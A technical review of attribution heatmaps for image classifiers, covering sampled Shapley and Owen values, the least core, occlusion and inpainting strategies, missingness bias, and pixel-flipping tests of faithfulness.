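The number of selections doubles with every extra patch. A 7 by 7 grid of patches has about 560 trillion selections, and a computer that runs the classifier a thousand times per second would need roughly 18,000 years to evaluate them all. For the 50,176 pixels of a VGG-16 input, the number of selections has more than 15,000 digits.

Software therefore estimates the values from a sample. The simplest approach is to draw random orders and average the changes. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) used 100 random orders for pictures with 64 patches, which gave 6,400 recorded changes per picture.

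Kernel SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, samples selections instead of orders. It runs the classifier on each selection and then looks for one number per patch such that the numbers of the visible patches add up as closely as possible to the recorded scores. This is a linear regression, and with all selections included it returns the exact Shapley values if a selection of s patches has the weight

(n - 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n - s)],

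where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s patches out of n. For 64 patches, the 64 selections with a single patch have a combined weight of 1, while the enormous number of selections with 32 patches have a combined weight of only 0.06. Nearly empty and nearly complete pictures therefore dominate the fit. LIME fits the same kind of regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb, so its numbers can differ from the Shapley values however many samples it takes.

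Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needs fewer classifier runs than sampling orders does to reach similar accuracy. It still takes a lot of computation for single pixels, and they used 50,000 samples per picture to explain a classifier of small handwritten digits.

Every sampled heatmap contains some chance error. With absent patches set to 0, a run that draws one random order for the toy picture returns (2, 1, -1) two times out of three and otherwise returns (1, 1, 0) or (2, 0, 0). Two such runs disagree half the time. The typical error for the third patch is 0.47 divided by the square root of the number of orders, so 100 orders reduce it to about 0.05, and halving that takes 400 orders. Checking the total does not reveal this error, because the changes along any order add up to exactly 2.

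On real pictures, the error can change which patches look most important. If a patch's effect varies between orders with a standard deviation of 1 logit unit, the typical error after 100 orders is 0.1. Two patches with true values of 0.30 and 0.25 would then be ranked wrongly in more than a third of runs, if their errors are independent. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, describe such differences between explanations of one image and one model as "clearly undesirable". Fixing the random seed makes every run return the same map, with the same error. Repeated runs with different seeds show how large the error is. For two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee plotted the spread of 200 estimates at each sample size, but few published heatmaps include this information.

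### Using gradients and layers

Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP avoid most of these classifier runs by using the network's internal computations. Their results only approximate the Shapley values, even with unlimited computing time.

Gradient SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, which averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from a baseline picture to the real one, then multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel's brightness. Sundararajan and Najmi treat Integrated Gradients as an extension of the Shapley value to quantities that change continuously. For the toy picture and a black baseline, the neuron is active all along the line, so the gradient stays at (1, 1, -1) and the map is (2, 1, -1). The Shapley map differs because the line never passes through a picture in which the third patch is bright and the other two are dark.

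Gradient SHAP draws many baselines at random, takes a random point on the line from each baseline to the input, and averages the results. When the all-0 and all-1 baselines are equally likely, its map for the toy example converges to (1.5, 0.5, -0.5), while the Shapley values for the same random baselines are (1.42, 0.42, -0.33). The random sampling also adds noise to the map.

Deep SHAP passes contributions back layer by layer, much as LRP does. It calculates Shapley values for each simple component of the network, such as a single ReLU, and divides them by the difference between the component's input and a reference value. It then multiplies these ratios along the paths through the network. Deep SHAP adapts an earlier method, DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.

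For the toy picture and a black baseline, Deep SHAP returns (2, 1, -1), the same as the LRP-0 map. It applies the Shapley formula to the ReLU only after summing the three contributions, so it leaves out the effect of revealing the third patch first. Two heatmaps labeled "SHAP" can therefore differ for the same picture and baseline even if neither has sampling noise.

### Grouping pixels into regions

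Another way to save classifier runs is to consider fewer orders. Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, arrange patches in a hierarchy of groups and larger groups. Only orders that keep every group together count towards the average. For 50 features, the full Shapley formula needs about 10¹⁵ evaluations. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) calculate that a hierarchy with three levels of 2, 5 and 5 parts needs only 4,096.

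Owen values depend on how the patches are grouped. In the toy example, with absent patches set to 0, grouping the first two patches gives (1.75, 0.75, -0.5), and grouping the last two gives (2, 0.75, -0.75). Both maps add up to 2, and neither equals the Shapley map.

The standard SHAP software cuts the picture into halves, quarters and ever smaller rectangles, whose edges often run straight through an object. Two methods from February 2026 try to find better regions. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy from the picture's colours. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions until one region covers everything. At each step it picks the pair with the smallest product of squared colour range, area and the square root of the perimeter, so regions of even colour and compact shape form first.

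ShapBPT then works back down the hierarchy, splitting the region with the largest total value first. It stops when it has used up its budget of classifier runs, typically 100, 500 or 1,000, and divides each remaining region's value equally among its pixels. Every split takes two runs, and exploring a balanced hierarchy to depth d takes on the order of 4^d runs, so a hierarchy that reaches the relevant object in few splits needs far fewer runs. With a fixed grey filling, the procedure is deterministic, so repeating it with the same budget and hierarchy gives the same map, but changing either can change the map.

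Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT in seven experiments of 274 to 621 pictures each and found that it outlined objects better than the rectangular hierarchy did. Colour accounted for much of the improvement. Removing colour from the merging rule reduced the best overlap between map and object by 24% on a sample of 100 pictures, while removing the perimeter reduced it by 4%. Because the colours come from the picture rather than the classifier, crisp outlines in a heatmap are weak evidence that the classifier used those outlines.

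One experiment avoids part of this problem by replacing the network with a formula that scores an image by the fraction of the object that is visible. The correct map is then known, and ShapBPT came closer to it than the rectangles did at every budget. However, this test suits ShapBPT, because the object's outline defines the formula and ShapBPT's regions tend to follow outlines.

The team also asked 20 graduate students to rank four kinds of heatmap for four pictures each. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, followed by GradCAM, a method that draws on a network's last convolutional layers, with 33%, LIME with 10% and the rectangular hierarchy with 6%. In pairwise comparisons, ShapBPT's advantage was clearly significant only over the rectangular hierarchy (p = 0.00008). The p-value was 0.079 against GradCAM and 0.092 against LIME. The students said they liked the clear, crisp presentation,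 but a heatmap can have that quality without being right about the classifier.

O-Shap, by Zhou and colleagues, groups pixels partly by the classifier's scores. An edge detector first divides the picture into small segments. O-Shap then runs the classifier on each segment alone, with average colour everywhere else, and merges neighbouring segments that get similar scores. This is meant to produce a hierarchy in which a region counts as positive for a class whenever one of its parts does, so that a region containing a dog's face also counts as "dog".

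Zhou and colleagues prove that their merging rule achieves this, but they assume that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. Real classifiers need not satisfy this assumption, and even the toy classifier does not. It gives the second patch alone a score of 1 and the third alone a score of 0, but it gives the two together a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

For a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, O-Shap's maps had an average overlap of 0.3375 with the true object outlines, compared with 0.2780 for SHAP. SHAP's maps agreed better with the rectangular boxes that annotators had drawn around objects, scoring 0.6149 against 0.4707 for O-Shap. O-Shap took 2.52 seconds per picture and SHAP took 3.65. Like the outline tests of ShapBPT, these comparisons give a map a higher score for locating the object, even if the classifier did not rely on it.

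### Does averaging hide what a patch did?

Better regions and more samples bring the estimate closer to an exact average, but a principled objection to Shapley values is that even an exact average can mislead. Most selections in it are fragments of the picture. A patch can raise the score when little else is visible and still lower the score of the complete picture. Its average may then be positive, so the heatmap shows the patch in red although the picture would score higher without it.

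Nagarajan and colleagues call such a patch or region a contextual distractor. In one photograph of a flagpole, a selection of patches had a "flagpole" logit of 9.87, and adding the flag lowered it to 7.05. The flag's Shapley value was still +3.76, because a flag is good evidence for a flagpole in selections that are weaker without it.

They also created the effect on purpose by training a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to distinguish dogs, cats and birds, after adding a red marker to all the dog pictures and 30% of the cat pictures. For each network, they kept 100 marked cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat logit when little evidence for a cat was visible and lowered it when a lot was visible. For the ResNet-50, the marker's average effect was +0.35 in the contexts with the weakest evidence and -0.37 in those with the strongest. The average Shapley value per marker patch was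 0.220 for the ResNet-50 and 0.419 for the transformer, so both sets of maps showed the marker as evidence for "cat".

Their proposal, published in October 2026, is to use the least core, also a concept from game theory. It too gives each patch a number, and the numbers add up to v(N), the score of the complete picture. Instead of averaging, it requires the numbers for the patches in every selection S to add up to at least v(S) - ε, where ε is the same for all selections and as small as possible. If the picture without the marker scores highly for "cat", the numbers for the other patches must add up to nearly that score, which leaves little for the marker. In the same experiment, the least core gave the marker patches an average of 0.041 for the ResNet-50 and -0.221 for the transformer.

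The difference also appeared in ordinary photographs. Nagarajan and colleagues selected 354 regions, such as flags and flames, whose effect on the ResNet-50 changed sign with context. These regions had an average Shapley value of 2.34, compared with 1.26 under the least core, and the Shapley value was higher for 82.5% of them. Among 200 control regions whose effect did not change sign, it was higher for only 33.1%. This links the gap to the change of sign, at least for regions selected this way, but does not show how common such regions are.

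The least core also has weaknesses. It often allows many solutions, so a further rule has to pick one. For the toy picture with absent patches at 0, the smallest possible ε is 0.5, and every map from (1.5, 1, -0.5) to (2, 0.5, -0.5) achieves it. The third toy patch is a contextual distractor, since it lowers the complete picture's score from 3 to 2, but the least core gives it -0.5, which is more than its Shapley value of -0.67. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Nagarajan and colleagues, which guarantees lower credit for a distractor only if ε is small enough.

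Shapley values are also hard to compute, because the number of requirements doubles with each added patch. For the marker experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 selections, including each patch with a probability of one half. Their proof depends on the requirement for the complete picture without the distractor, a selection that this sampling will almost never draw. The theorem therefore does not directly cover the maps they computed, although the measured differences are in the direction it predicts.

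The best defence of Shapley values is that the effect of removing a patch from the complete picture is also a poor measure of the patch's share. Suppose a score is the larger of two patches' brightness values, and both are 1. Blacking out either patch alone doesn't change the score, so each would get zero even though together they produce the whole score. Shapley values give each patch half, which is possible only because they also consider incomplete pictures. Giving more weight to nearly complete pictures would bring this problem back, and Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting can hide a feature's real support for a class.

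Some evidence also suggests that people divide credit this way. Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score of 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value of each is +1, even though adding either symptom to the other lowers the score. The answers of 30 people agreed better with Shapley values than with the alternative. However, the least core also gives each symptom +1, so this example does not favour Shapley values over the least core, and two symptoms are much simpler than a photograph.

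*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the dispute as one between two equally valid kinds of explanation. Shapley values describe the average importance of features in the neighbourhood of an input, while a minimal sufficient subset, the smallest set of features that is enough for the prediction, describes what the model used on that input alone. On this view, the flag's +3.76 is correct as an average importance, and the mistake is to read it as the flag's effect on the complete photograph. Measuring that effect takes only one more run of the classifier, with the flag covered and everything else visible.

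## What replaces a removed part of an image

Removing the flag from a photograph means replacing it with something else, because a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 can only process a complete grid of numbers. Even a black square consists of brightness values that the network processes as part of the picture. Shapley values, LIME and most tests of heatmaps therefore compare the original picture with altered ones, and the result depends on what fills the patch as well as on which patch is removed. Shapley values are especially sensitive to a poor filling, because most of the pictures used to compute them have several patches replaced.

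The full procedure for removing part of an image is called an occlusion strategy. It includes the number and shape of the patches and what fills them. Blücher and colleagues also count the classifier as part of the strategy, because a grey square that distorts one network's output may hardly affect another's.

### Six ways to remove a patch

| Method | What goes into the gap | Does it use the rest of the picture? |
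|---|---|---|
| Average colour | One fixed colour, the mean of the whole data set | No |
| Patch from another image | The content of a random training picture | No |
| Colour from the same image | One flat colour drawn from the picture's own colours | Yes, but only its colours |
| Inpainting from surrounding pixels | A continuation of the colours at the edge of the gap | Yes |
| Diffusion inpainting | New content from an image generator | Yes |
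| Dropping tokens | Nothing, because the network receives fewer patches | Not applicable |

Filling the removed part with the average colour takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it leaves a flat square with hard edges. A patch from another image has natural texture but may add an unrelated object, such as part of a duck in a picture of a dog. A colour from the same image fits the scene's colours better but is still flat. Inpainting from surrounding pixels avoids a sharp boundary and works best for small gaps.

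Diffusion inpainting fills the gap using a generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures step by step. The generator invents content that fits the visible part of the photograph. Like the two methods that draw a patch or a colour at random, it can produce a different filling each time. Averaging the score over several fillings reduces the effect of this variation, but each additional filling requires another run of the classifier.

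### Marginal and conditional replacement

Most of these methods approximate one of two ideals. In both, the score for a set of visible patches is the average over many possible fillings of the hidden region. Marginal replacement draws the fillings from the same region in all pictures, whatever the visible part shows. Conditional replacement, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP values, draws them only from pictures whose visible part matches that of the image being explained.

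The toy classifier, max(0, x1 + x2 - x3), shows the difference between marginal and conditional replacement. Suppose that half of all pictures are (2, 1, 1) and the other half are (0, 0, 1), and that we hide the first patch of (2, 1, 1). Marginal replacement fills the patch with 2 or 0 equally often, which gives scores of 2 and 0. The average is 1, so hiding the patch lowers the score from 2 to 1. Conditional replacement always fills the patch with 2, because the first patch has brightness 2 whenever the second has brightness 1, so the score stays at 2.

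Marginal replacement measures how much the classifier's calculation depends on the pixel values in a patch, while conditional replacement measures how much the patch adds to what the rest of the image already shows. For example, if a generator fills the gap where a dog's ear was with another ear, the "dog" score may not change. The ear then gets an attribution near zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on ears. That attribution is correct as a measure of what the ear adds to the rest of the image, but it doesn't mean that the classifier ignores ears.

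Marginal replacement can create pictures that never occur, such as (0, 1, 1) in the toy example. Conditional replacement avoids them, but it can give credit to features that the classifier ignores, as in the example of the sky and the aeroplane. It also requires a model of which fillings are likely, as Sarpong and Commey note. A diffusion generator only approximates such a model, because it reflects the pictures it was trained on, which may differ from those the classifier was trained on.

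### The objection to altered pictures

The main objection to these methods is that the altered pictures are "out of distribution", meaning unlike the pictures the classifier learned from. The argument has four premises:

1. A classifier's training gives us reason to trust its scores only on pictures similar to its training data.
2. A picture with a replaced patch is often unlike the training data.
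3. The score may therefore react to the replacement itself, for example to a grey square's edges.
4. The method attributes the whole change in score to the loss of the patch's original content.

If all four premises are true, part of the heatmap shows how the classifier reacts to grey squares. The first two are hard to dispute for flat fillings, and the fourth describes how the methods work. The third needs evidence, because a network could in principle ignore a grey square and classify the image from what remains.

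For *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. With half of each picture blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seems to have classified the pattern of squares, since a picture full of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword puzzle. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient regions first, which is hard to explain by lost evidence.

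They named this distortion missingness bias. It also appeared when removed regions were filled with the average colour or random colours, and in other convolutional networks, including VGG-16. Very large patches reduced it, and so did blurring a region instead of blacking it out. However, a blurred region still contains information, and the researchers could roughly recognise the subject of a picture they had blurred completely.

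The bias from grey squares seems to matter even if a heatmap mainly has to put the patches in the right order. The bias would cancel out in the ranking if every square lowered the score by the same amount, but Jain and colleagues' test of LIME suggests that it does not. They made maps of the same pictures with eight filling colours and compared the top patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the top patches agreed hardly more often than those of random maps. Some of this disagreement may be sampling error, since each map used only 1,000 altered pictures to estimate values for 196 patches.

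### Measuring and correcting missingness bias

The usual measure of missingness bias compares how often the classifier predicts each class before and after random removal. If p is the fraction of altered images for which it predicts a class and q is the fraction of originals, the bias is the sum of p × log(p / q) over all classes. Suppose a classifier of brain scans predicts "tumour" and "healthy" equally often for the original scans, but predicts "healthy" for 90% of the altered ones. The bias is then 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37.

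This measure counts every shift as bias, even when masking hides the tumour and the scan should therefore look healthier. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, address this with scans in which the tumour remains visible. In one of their examples, masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy". The skew towards "healthy" persisted even when they left the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, unmasked.

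One remedy is to train the classifier on altered pictures. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 on its training pictures with half the patches blacked out, and its predictions then changed much less when they removed patches. But retraining produces a different network, and a heatmap of the new network may not describe the old one.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs less computation and leaves the network unchanged. Each new logit for an altered picture is a weighted sum of the classifier's original logits for that picture, plus a constant. They choose the weights so that the corrected prediction matches the original prediction for the complete picture as often as possible. This reduced the bias in medical images, text and tables, sometimes by more than retraining did. They conclude that the bias is often superficial, meaning that simple arithmetic on the outputs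 can correct it.

The correction has a drawback for explanation because its training rewards the original answer even when the altered picture no longer contains the evidence for it. The heatmap also reflects both the network and the correction, so a study should report the correction as part of its method.

### Dropping tokens inside a vision transformer

Vision transformers allow more direct removal. Such a network cuts the picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the software can remove a patch by deleting its token before the first attention layer. The other tokens still encode their original positions. If a region covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues delete the whole token, which removes slightly more than intended.

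With this method, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the picture. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples, in which transformers still classify a picture correctly after losing tokens, while a ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked version.

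Part of the transformer's advantage comes from the network itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of dropping tokens, the transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet-50, though more than with dropped tokens. A built-in way of handling missing data is not always neutral. Sridhar and colleagues found that the native handling of missing values in XGBoost, a widely used method for tabular data, could increase the bias. The best evidence that dropping tokens is neutral for Jain and colleagues' transformer is that retraining it with dropped tokens barely changed how it responded to removal.

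Token dropping also makes LIME maps independent of the filling colour, since nothing is filled in. The maps are therefore guaranteed to agree perfectly across colours, whether or not they are correct.

### The leak through the outline

Removal can also leave too much information in the picture. Suppose a heatmap highlights exactly the pixels of a bird, and someone paints them grey. The bird's colours and feathers are gone, but its silhouette remains, and a classifier might still recognise the bird by its shape.

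Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much information such outlines can carry. They tested eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. For each picture, they made a mask that recorded only which pixels a method had ranked as most important. They then trained a new network to predict the class from the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

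This experiment shows that the information is there, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it, because the network was trained on masks and most classifiers are not. The leak is most serious in tests that retrain the classifier on altered pictures, since the new classifier can learn to use the outlines.

Rong and colleagues address the leak by making the filled pixels hard to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn the rule. A network trained to spot filled pixels made almost no errors when the filling was a fixed colour and many more with this method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature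 Attribution* (2026) uses Rong and colleagues' procedure to check its results for the leak.

### Comparing fillings with the R-OMS score

Blücher and colleagues compare occlusion strategies with a score called R-OMS, short for "reference-out-of-model-scope". They remove patches from a picture in random order until none are left, and at each stage they record the probability of the class the network predicted for the original picture. R-OMS is the average of this probability over all stages and many orders. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means the network still recognises the original class when much of the picture is missing.

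The R-OMS score tracks the original class because the network's confidence in its top class can be misleading. If a network confidently predicts "checkerboard" for an image of a dog covered in squares, its R-OMS score is low.

To see which choices matter most, they varied the filling, the network, and the number and shape of the patches, and summarised how much each changed R-OMS.

| Choice | Spread in R-OMS |
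|---|---|
| Filling | 0.188 |
| Number of patches | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of patches | 0.037 |

Changing the filling typically moved the average probability by about 19 percentage points, more than the other three choices combined. These figures depend on which options the researchers included, and a more unusual filling or network could have increased the spread for that choice.

Diffusion inpainting had the highest R-OMS scores, close to those from dropping tokens in a transformer. Patches from other training images scored low even though their content was natural, because they added evidence for other classes. Flat colours and patches from other images worked better with a few large patches, while both kinds of inpainting worked better with many small ones. Patches that followed the outlines of objects raised the scores for the simple fillings, though the leak may account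 for part of the increase.

Despite the figure of 0.055 for the network, networks can differ greatly in how they respond to flat fillings. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s with the same architecture but different training. Grey patches quickly misled the standard version, but the other still recognised the original class in heavily covered pictures. It had been trained with strong augmentation, which means its training included altered copies of the pictures. Blücher and colleagues think this taught it to ignore flat, uninformative patches and use what remained.

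The explanation is plausible, since an alteration that occurs equally often in every class does not help a network tell the classes apart. But the comparison does not prove it, because the two training procedures may have differed in other ways. Jain and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 is more direct evidence that training on covered pictures makes a network tolerate them. Differences between the two networks' heatmaps could reflect their different tolerance of grey squares more than any difference in how they recognise objects.

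A high R-OMS score also does not guarantee good removal, because it measures whether the network still recognises the class, not how much of the evidence is gone. A method that put the original pixels back would remove nothing, yet it would keep the probability high to the end.

### Patch shapes and soft edges

How a picture is divided can affect the finished heatmap more than its small effect on R-OMS suggests. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared more than 300 combinations of patch shape, sampling and formula on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks. They rated the maps by symmetric relevance gain (SRG), an area between two removal curves like the one Gibaru and Nyiri used to measure faithfulness.

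In all their removals, the filling was strongest at the centre of a patch and faded into the original picture around its border. This let them give each pixel its own number, an average of the numbers of nearby patches, weighted by how strongly removing each patch had altered the pixel. If removing two patches with the numbers 4 and 2 altered a pixel equally, the pixel would get 3.

The table shows some of their average SRG scores in percent. SLIC is an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. RISE gives each patch the average score of the altered pictures in which the patch is visible.

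| Patches | Numbers given to | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | Whole patches | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Square grid | Single pixels | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | Whole patches | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Single pixels | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Switching from squares to SLIC patches raised the score for whole patches by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while switching between the three formulas changed it by at most 1.2. Sampling mattered more than either. With the largest samples, SHAP scored 24.0 when patches were selected at random and 18.8 when most selections left the picture nearly full or nearly empty. LIME's score rose from 6.8 with 50 random selections to 25.8 with several thousand.

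These results are weaker evidence about soft edges themselves, because no combination had hard edges. They show that numbers for single pixels, which soft edges made possible, did better than numbers for whole patches. They also show that a comparison between "LIME" and "SHAP" may really be a comparison between two patch shapes or sample sizes.

### Realistic replacement

Much recent work tries to make the altered picture look natural. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, show examples in which deleting, blurring or averaging random pixels changes a network's prediction even though most of the content remains visible. They instead use the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the 10 to 50% of the picture that is most relevant according to the heatmap, so that it shows the class the network ranked second. The heatmap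 gets credit only if the prediction changes to that class.

This excludes absurd answers such as "jigsaw puzzle", but it also changes what the test measures. The generator adds evidence for another class as well as removing evidence for the first, so the test shows whether repainting a region can turn one class into another. It also works only for classes that the generator can draw, so Cohen and colleagues chose pictures of those classes. They stopped at 50% because the generator often added another object when it filled larger gaps.

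In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues applied the same generator to drone photographs of harbour seals. They tested a detector, a network that locates objects as well as naming them. When they replaced the seals with ice or water in 44 photographs, the detector found no seals in 36 of them. When they kept the seals and changed the background, it stopped detecting them in only 42 of 660 pictures. These results are good evidence that this detector relies mainly on the seals and not on their surroundings.

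Realistic filling is still slow for heatmaps that need thousands of altered pictures. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a speed of 50,000 generated pictures in five days on one processor. At that rate, a Shapley map based on 6,400 altered pictures would take about 15 hours, although newer generators can be much faster.

### What a controlled perturbation requires

A change in the classifier's score can be attributed to one feature only if that feature changes, everything else stays fixed, and every image is changed in the same way. Even small technical choices can alter more than the intended feature. A mask with a soft edge also changes neighbouring patches, and a mask that extends beyond a seal removes some of the ice around it.

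Keeping everything else fixed means using the same classifier, target score and patch layout, and controlling any randomness in the filling. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used one random seed and the same generator settings. Even so, two similar-looking replacements could produce opposite results, with no detection in one and a detection at 0.45 confidence in the other. As with sampled Shapley values, only repeated runs with different seeds can show how much such a result depends on chance.

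The same replacement rule can change some images more than others. A grey square hardly alters an overcast sky but greatly alters a red rose. If a study covers patches with grey in both kinds of picture, the classification of roses may seem to depend more on single patches only because the grey changed those pictures more. Recording how much the pixel values changed in each picture would reveal this.

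In another experiment, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried to replace the seals with boats in 44 pictures. The generator added a convincing boat in 20 of them and removed the seal without adding a boat in the other 24. The detector stopped finding seals in 10 of the pictures with boats and 16 of those without, so the overall rate of 59% (26 of 44) mixes the effects of two different changes.

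## Testing heatmaps by removing pixels in order

Researchers also remove parts of pictures to test finished heatmaps. If a heatmap is faithful, the classifier's score should fall quickly when the patches with the highest values are removed first, and slowly when those with the lowest values are removed first. Pixel flipping scores heatmaps this way. The test doesn't require knowing the correct explanation in advance, so researchers often use it to decide which attribution method is best. But the result depends on the occlusion strategy, and filling the removed patches differently can change which method ranks first.

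### How pixel flipping works

The test takes a classifier, some pictures and their heatmaps, and has five steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches. If the heatmap has a number for every pixel, average the numbers within each patch.
2. Sort the patches from the highest number to the lowest.
3. Replace the top patch, run the classifier on the altered picture and record the target score.
4. Replace the next patch too, keep the earlier replacements in place, and record the score again. Continue to the end of the list or to a fixed share of the picture.
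5. Repeat this for many pictures and average the curves.

Removing pixels from most to least influential is called MIF, for "most influential first", and the reverse order is called LIF, for "least influential first". The area under a curve is the average of all recorded scores, including the score of the intact picture. A faithful heatmap should have a small MIF area and a large LIF area.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, call MIF "deletion" and compare it with "insertion", which starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the most important pixels first. If both use the same filling, insertion produces the same pictures as LIF in reverse order. In practice, deletion often uses black and insertion often uses blur, so the two tests differ in filling as well as order.

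The toy classifier, max(0, x1 + x2 - x3), shows how much the filling matters. For the picture (2, 1, 1), the LRP-alpha-beta map was (2.67, 1.33, -2). Sorting these numbers from highest to lowest gives the order 1, 2, 3, while sorting them by absolute value gives 1, 3, 2.

| Removed patches set to | Order of removal | Recorded scores | MIF area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
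| 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 |

With a fill value of 0, the order 1, 2, 3 does better. In the other order, removing the third patch raises the score from 0 to 1, because light in that patch lowered the score. With a fill value of 1, only replacing the first patch changes the picture, so both orders produce the same curve and the test gives no reason to prefer either map.

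Pixel flipping also uses only the order of the patches and ignores the size of their scores. The five LRP rules gave different heatmaps for the toy picture, but they all rank the patches 1, 2, 3, as does the Shapley map for a black baseline. All six maps therefore get the same result, although they differ on whether the third patch counted against the class or had no effect.

### The region-perturbation test

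Bach and colleagues first applied the procedure to pictures whose pixels had only two possible values, so they could remove a pixel by flipping its value. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant square. After 100 squares, they had replaced 15.7% of the picture. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

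Their measure is the area over the curve, or the average drop from the original score:

AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) - f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the original picture, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. The result is then averaged over all pictures. For the toy picture with zero filling and the order 1, 2, 3, the drops are 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the AOPC is 1.5. This is the original score of 2 minus the MIF area of 0.5, so a large AOPC means the same as a small MIF area.

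Samek and colleagues used 5,040 pictures from each of three collections: SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain scenes, and ILSVRC2012, a part of ImageNet. They compared LRP with the size of the gradient and with deconvolution, a method that projects a network's activity back to the pixels while discarding negative signals. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second.

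The gradient maps did worse than a random order on SUN397 but better than random on MIT Places, at least for the first squares. Both tests used the same network, trained on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues think the gradient failed on SUN397 because those pictures were less like the training data, where the network's score may vary erratically from one pixel to the next. A method's ranking can therefore depend on which pictures are used.

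AOPC scores also depend on the pictures. They were higher for ILSVRC2012, whose pictures mostly show distinct objects, than for the scene collections, where evidence for a class may be spread across the whole picture. They also rose as a small network became more accurate during training. A method that scores higher on one network is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores lower on another.

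All five researchers had also helped to develop LRP. They argued that the test doesn't favour LRP, because it makes no use of the conservation rule, and they used classifiers that other groups had trained. This fairly answers the charge that they built the test around their own method. But they filled the removed areas only with squares of random noise, so their ranking may depend on that choice.

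### Forty set-ups and many different winners

Blücher and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They combined five fillings, four numbers of patches (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two ResNet-50s, giving 40 set-ups. In each one, they used 100 random ImageNet pictures to rank a group of attribution methods, including LRP, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, along with a random order.

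The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings by MIF and 23 by LIF. The rankings differed in more than their lowest places, as this comparison of three methods shows.

| Place | Patches from other pictures, MIF | Patches from other pictures, LIF | Diffusion inpainting, MIF | Diffusion inpainting, LIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
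| 3 | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |

Integrated Gradients ranks first in two columns and last in the other two, so anyone who published only one column could report a clear winner without making a calculation error.

Much of the disagreement depends on the random order's score (R-OMS). Suppose removing patches at random leaves an average probability of 0.2 for the original class. A heatmap's MIF area can then be at most 0.2 better than random, because a probability cannot fall below zero, while its LIF area can be up to 0.8 better. If the random order leaves an average of 0.8, these limits are reversed. When there is little room for improvement, small chance differences can decide the ranking.

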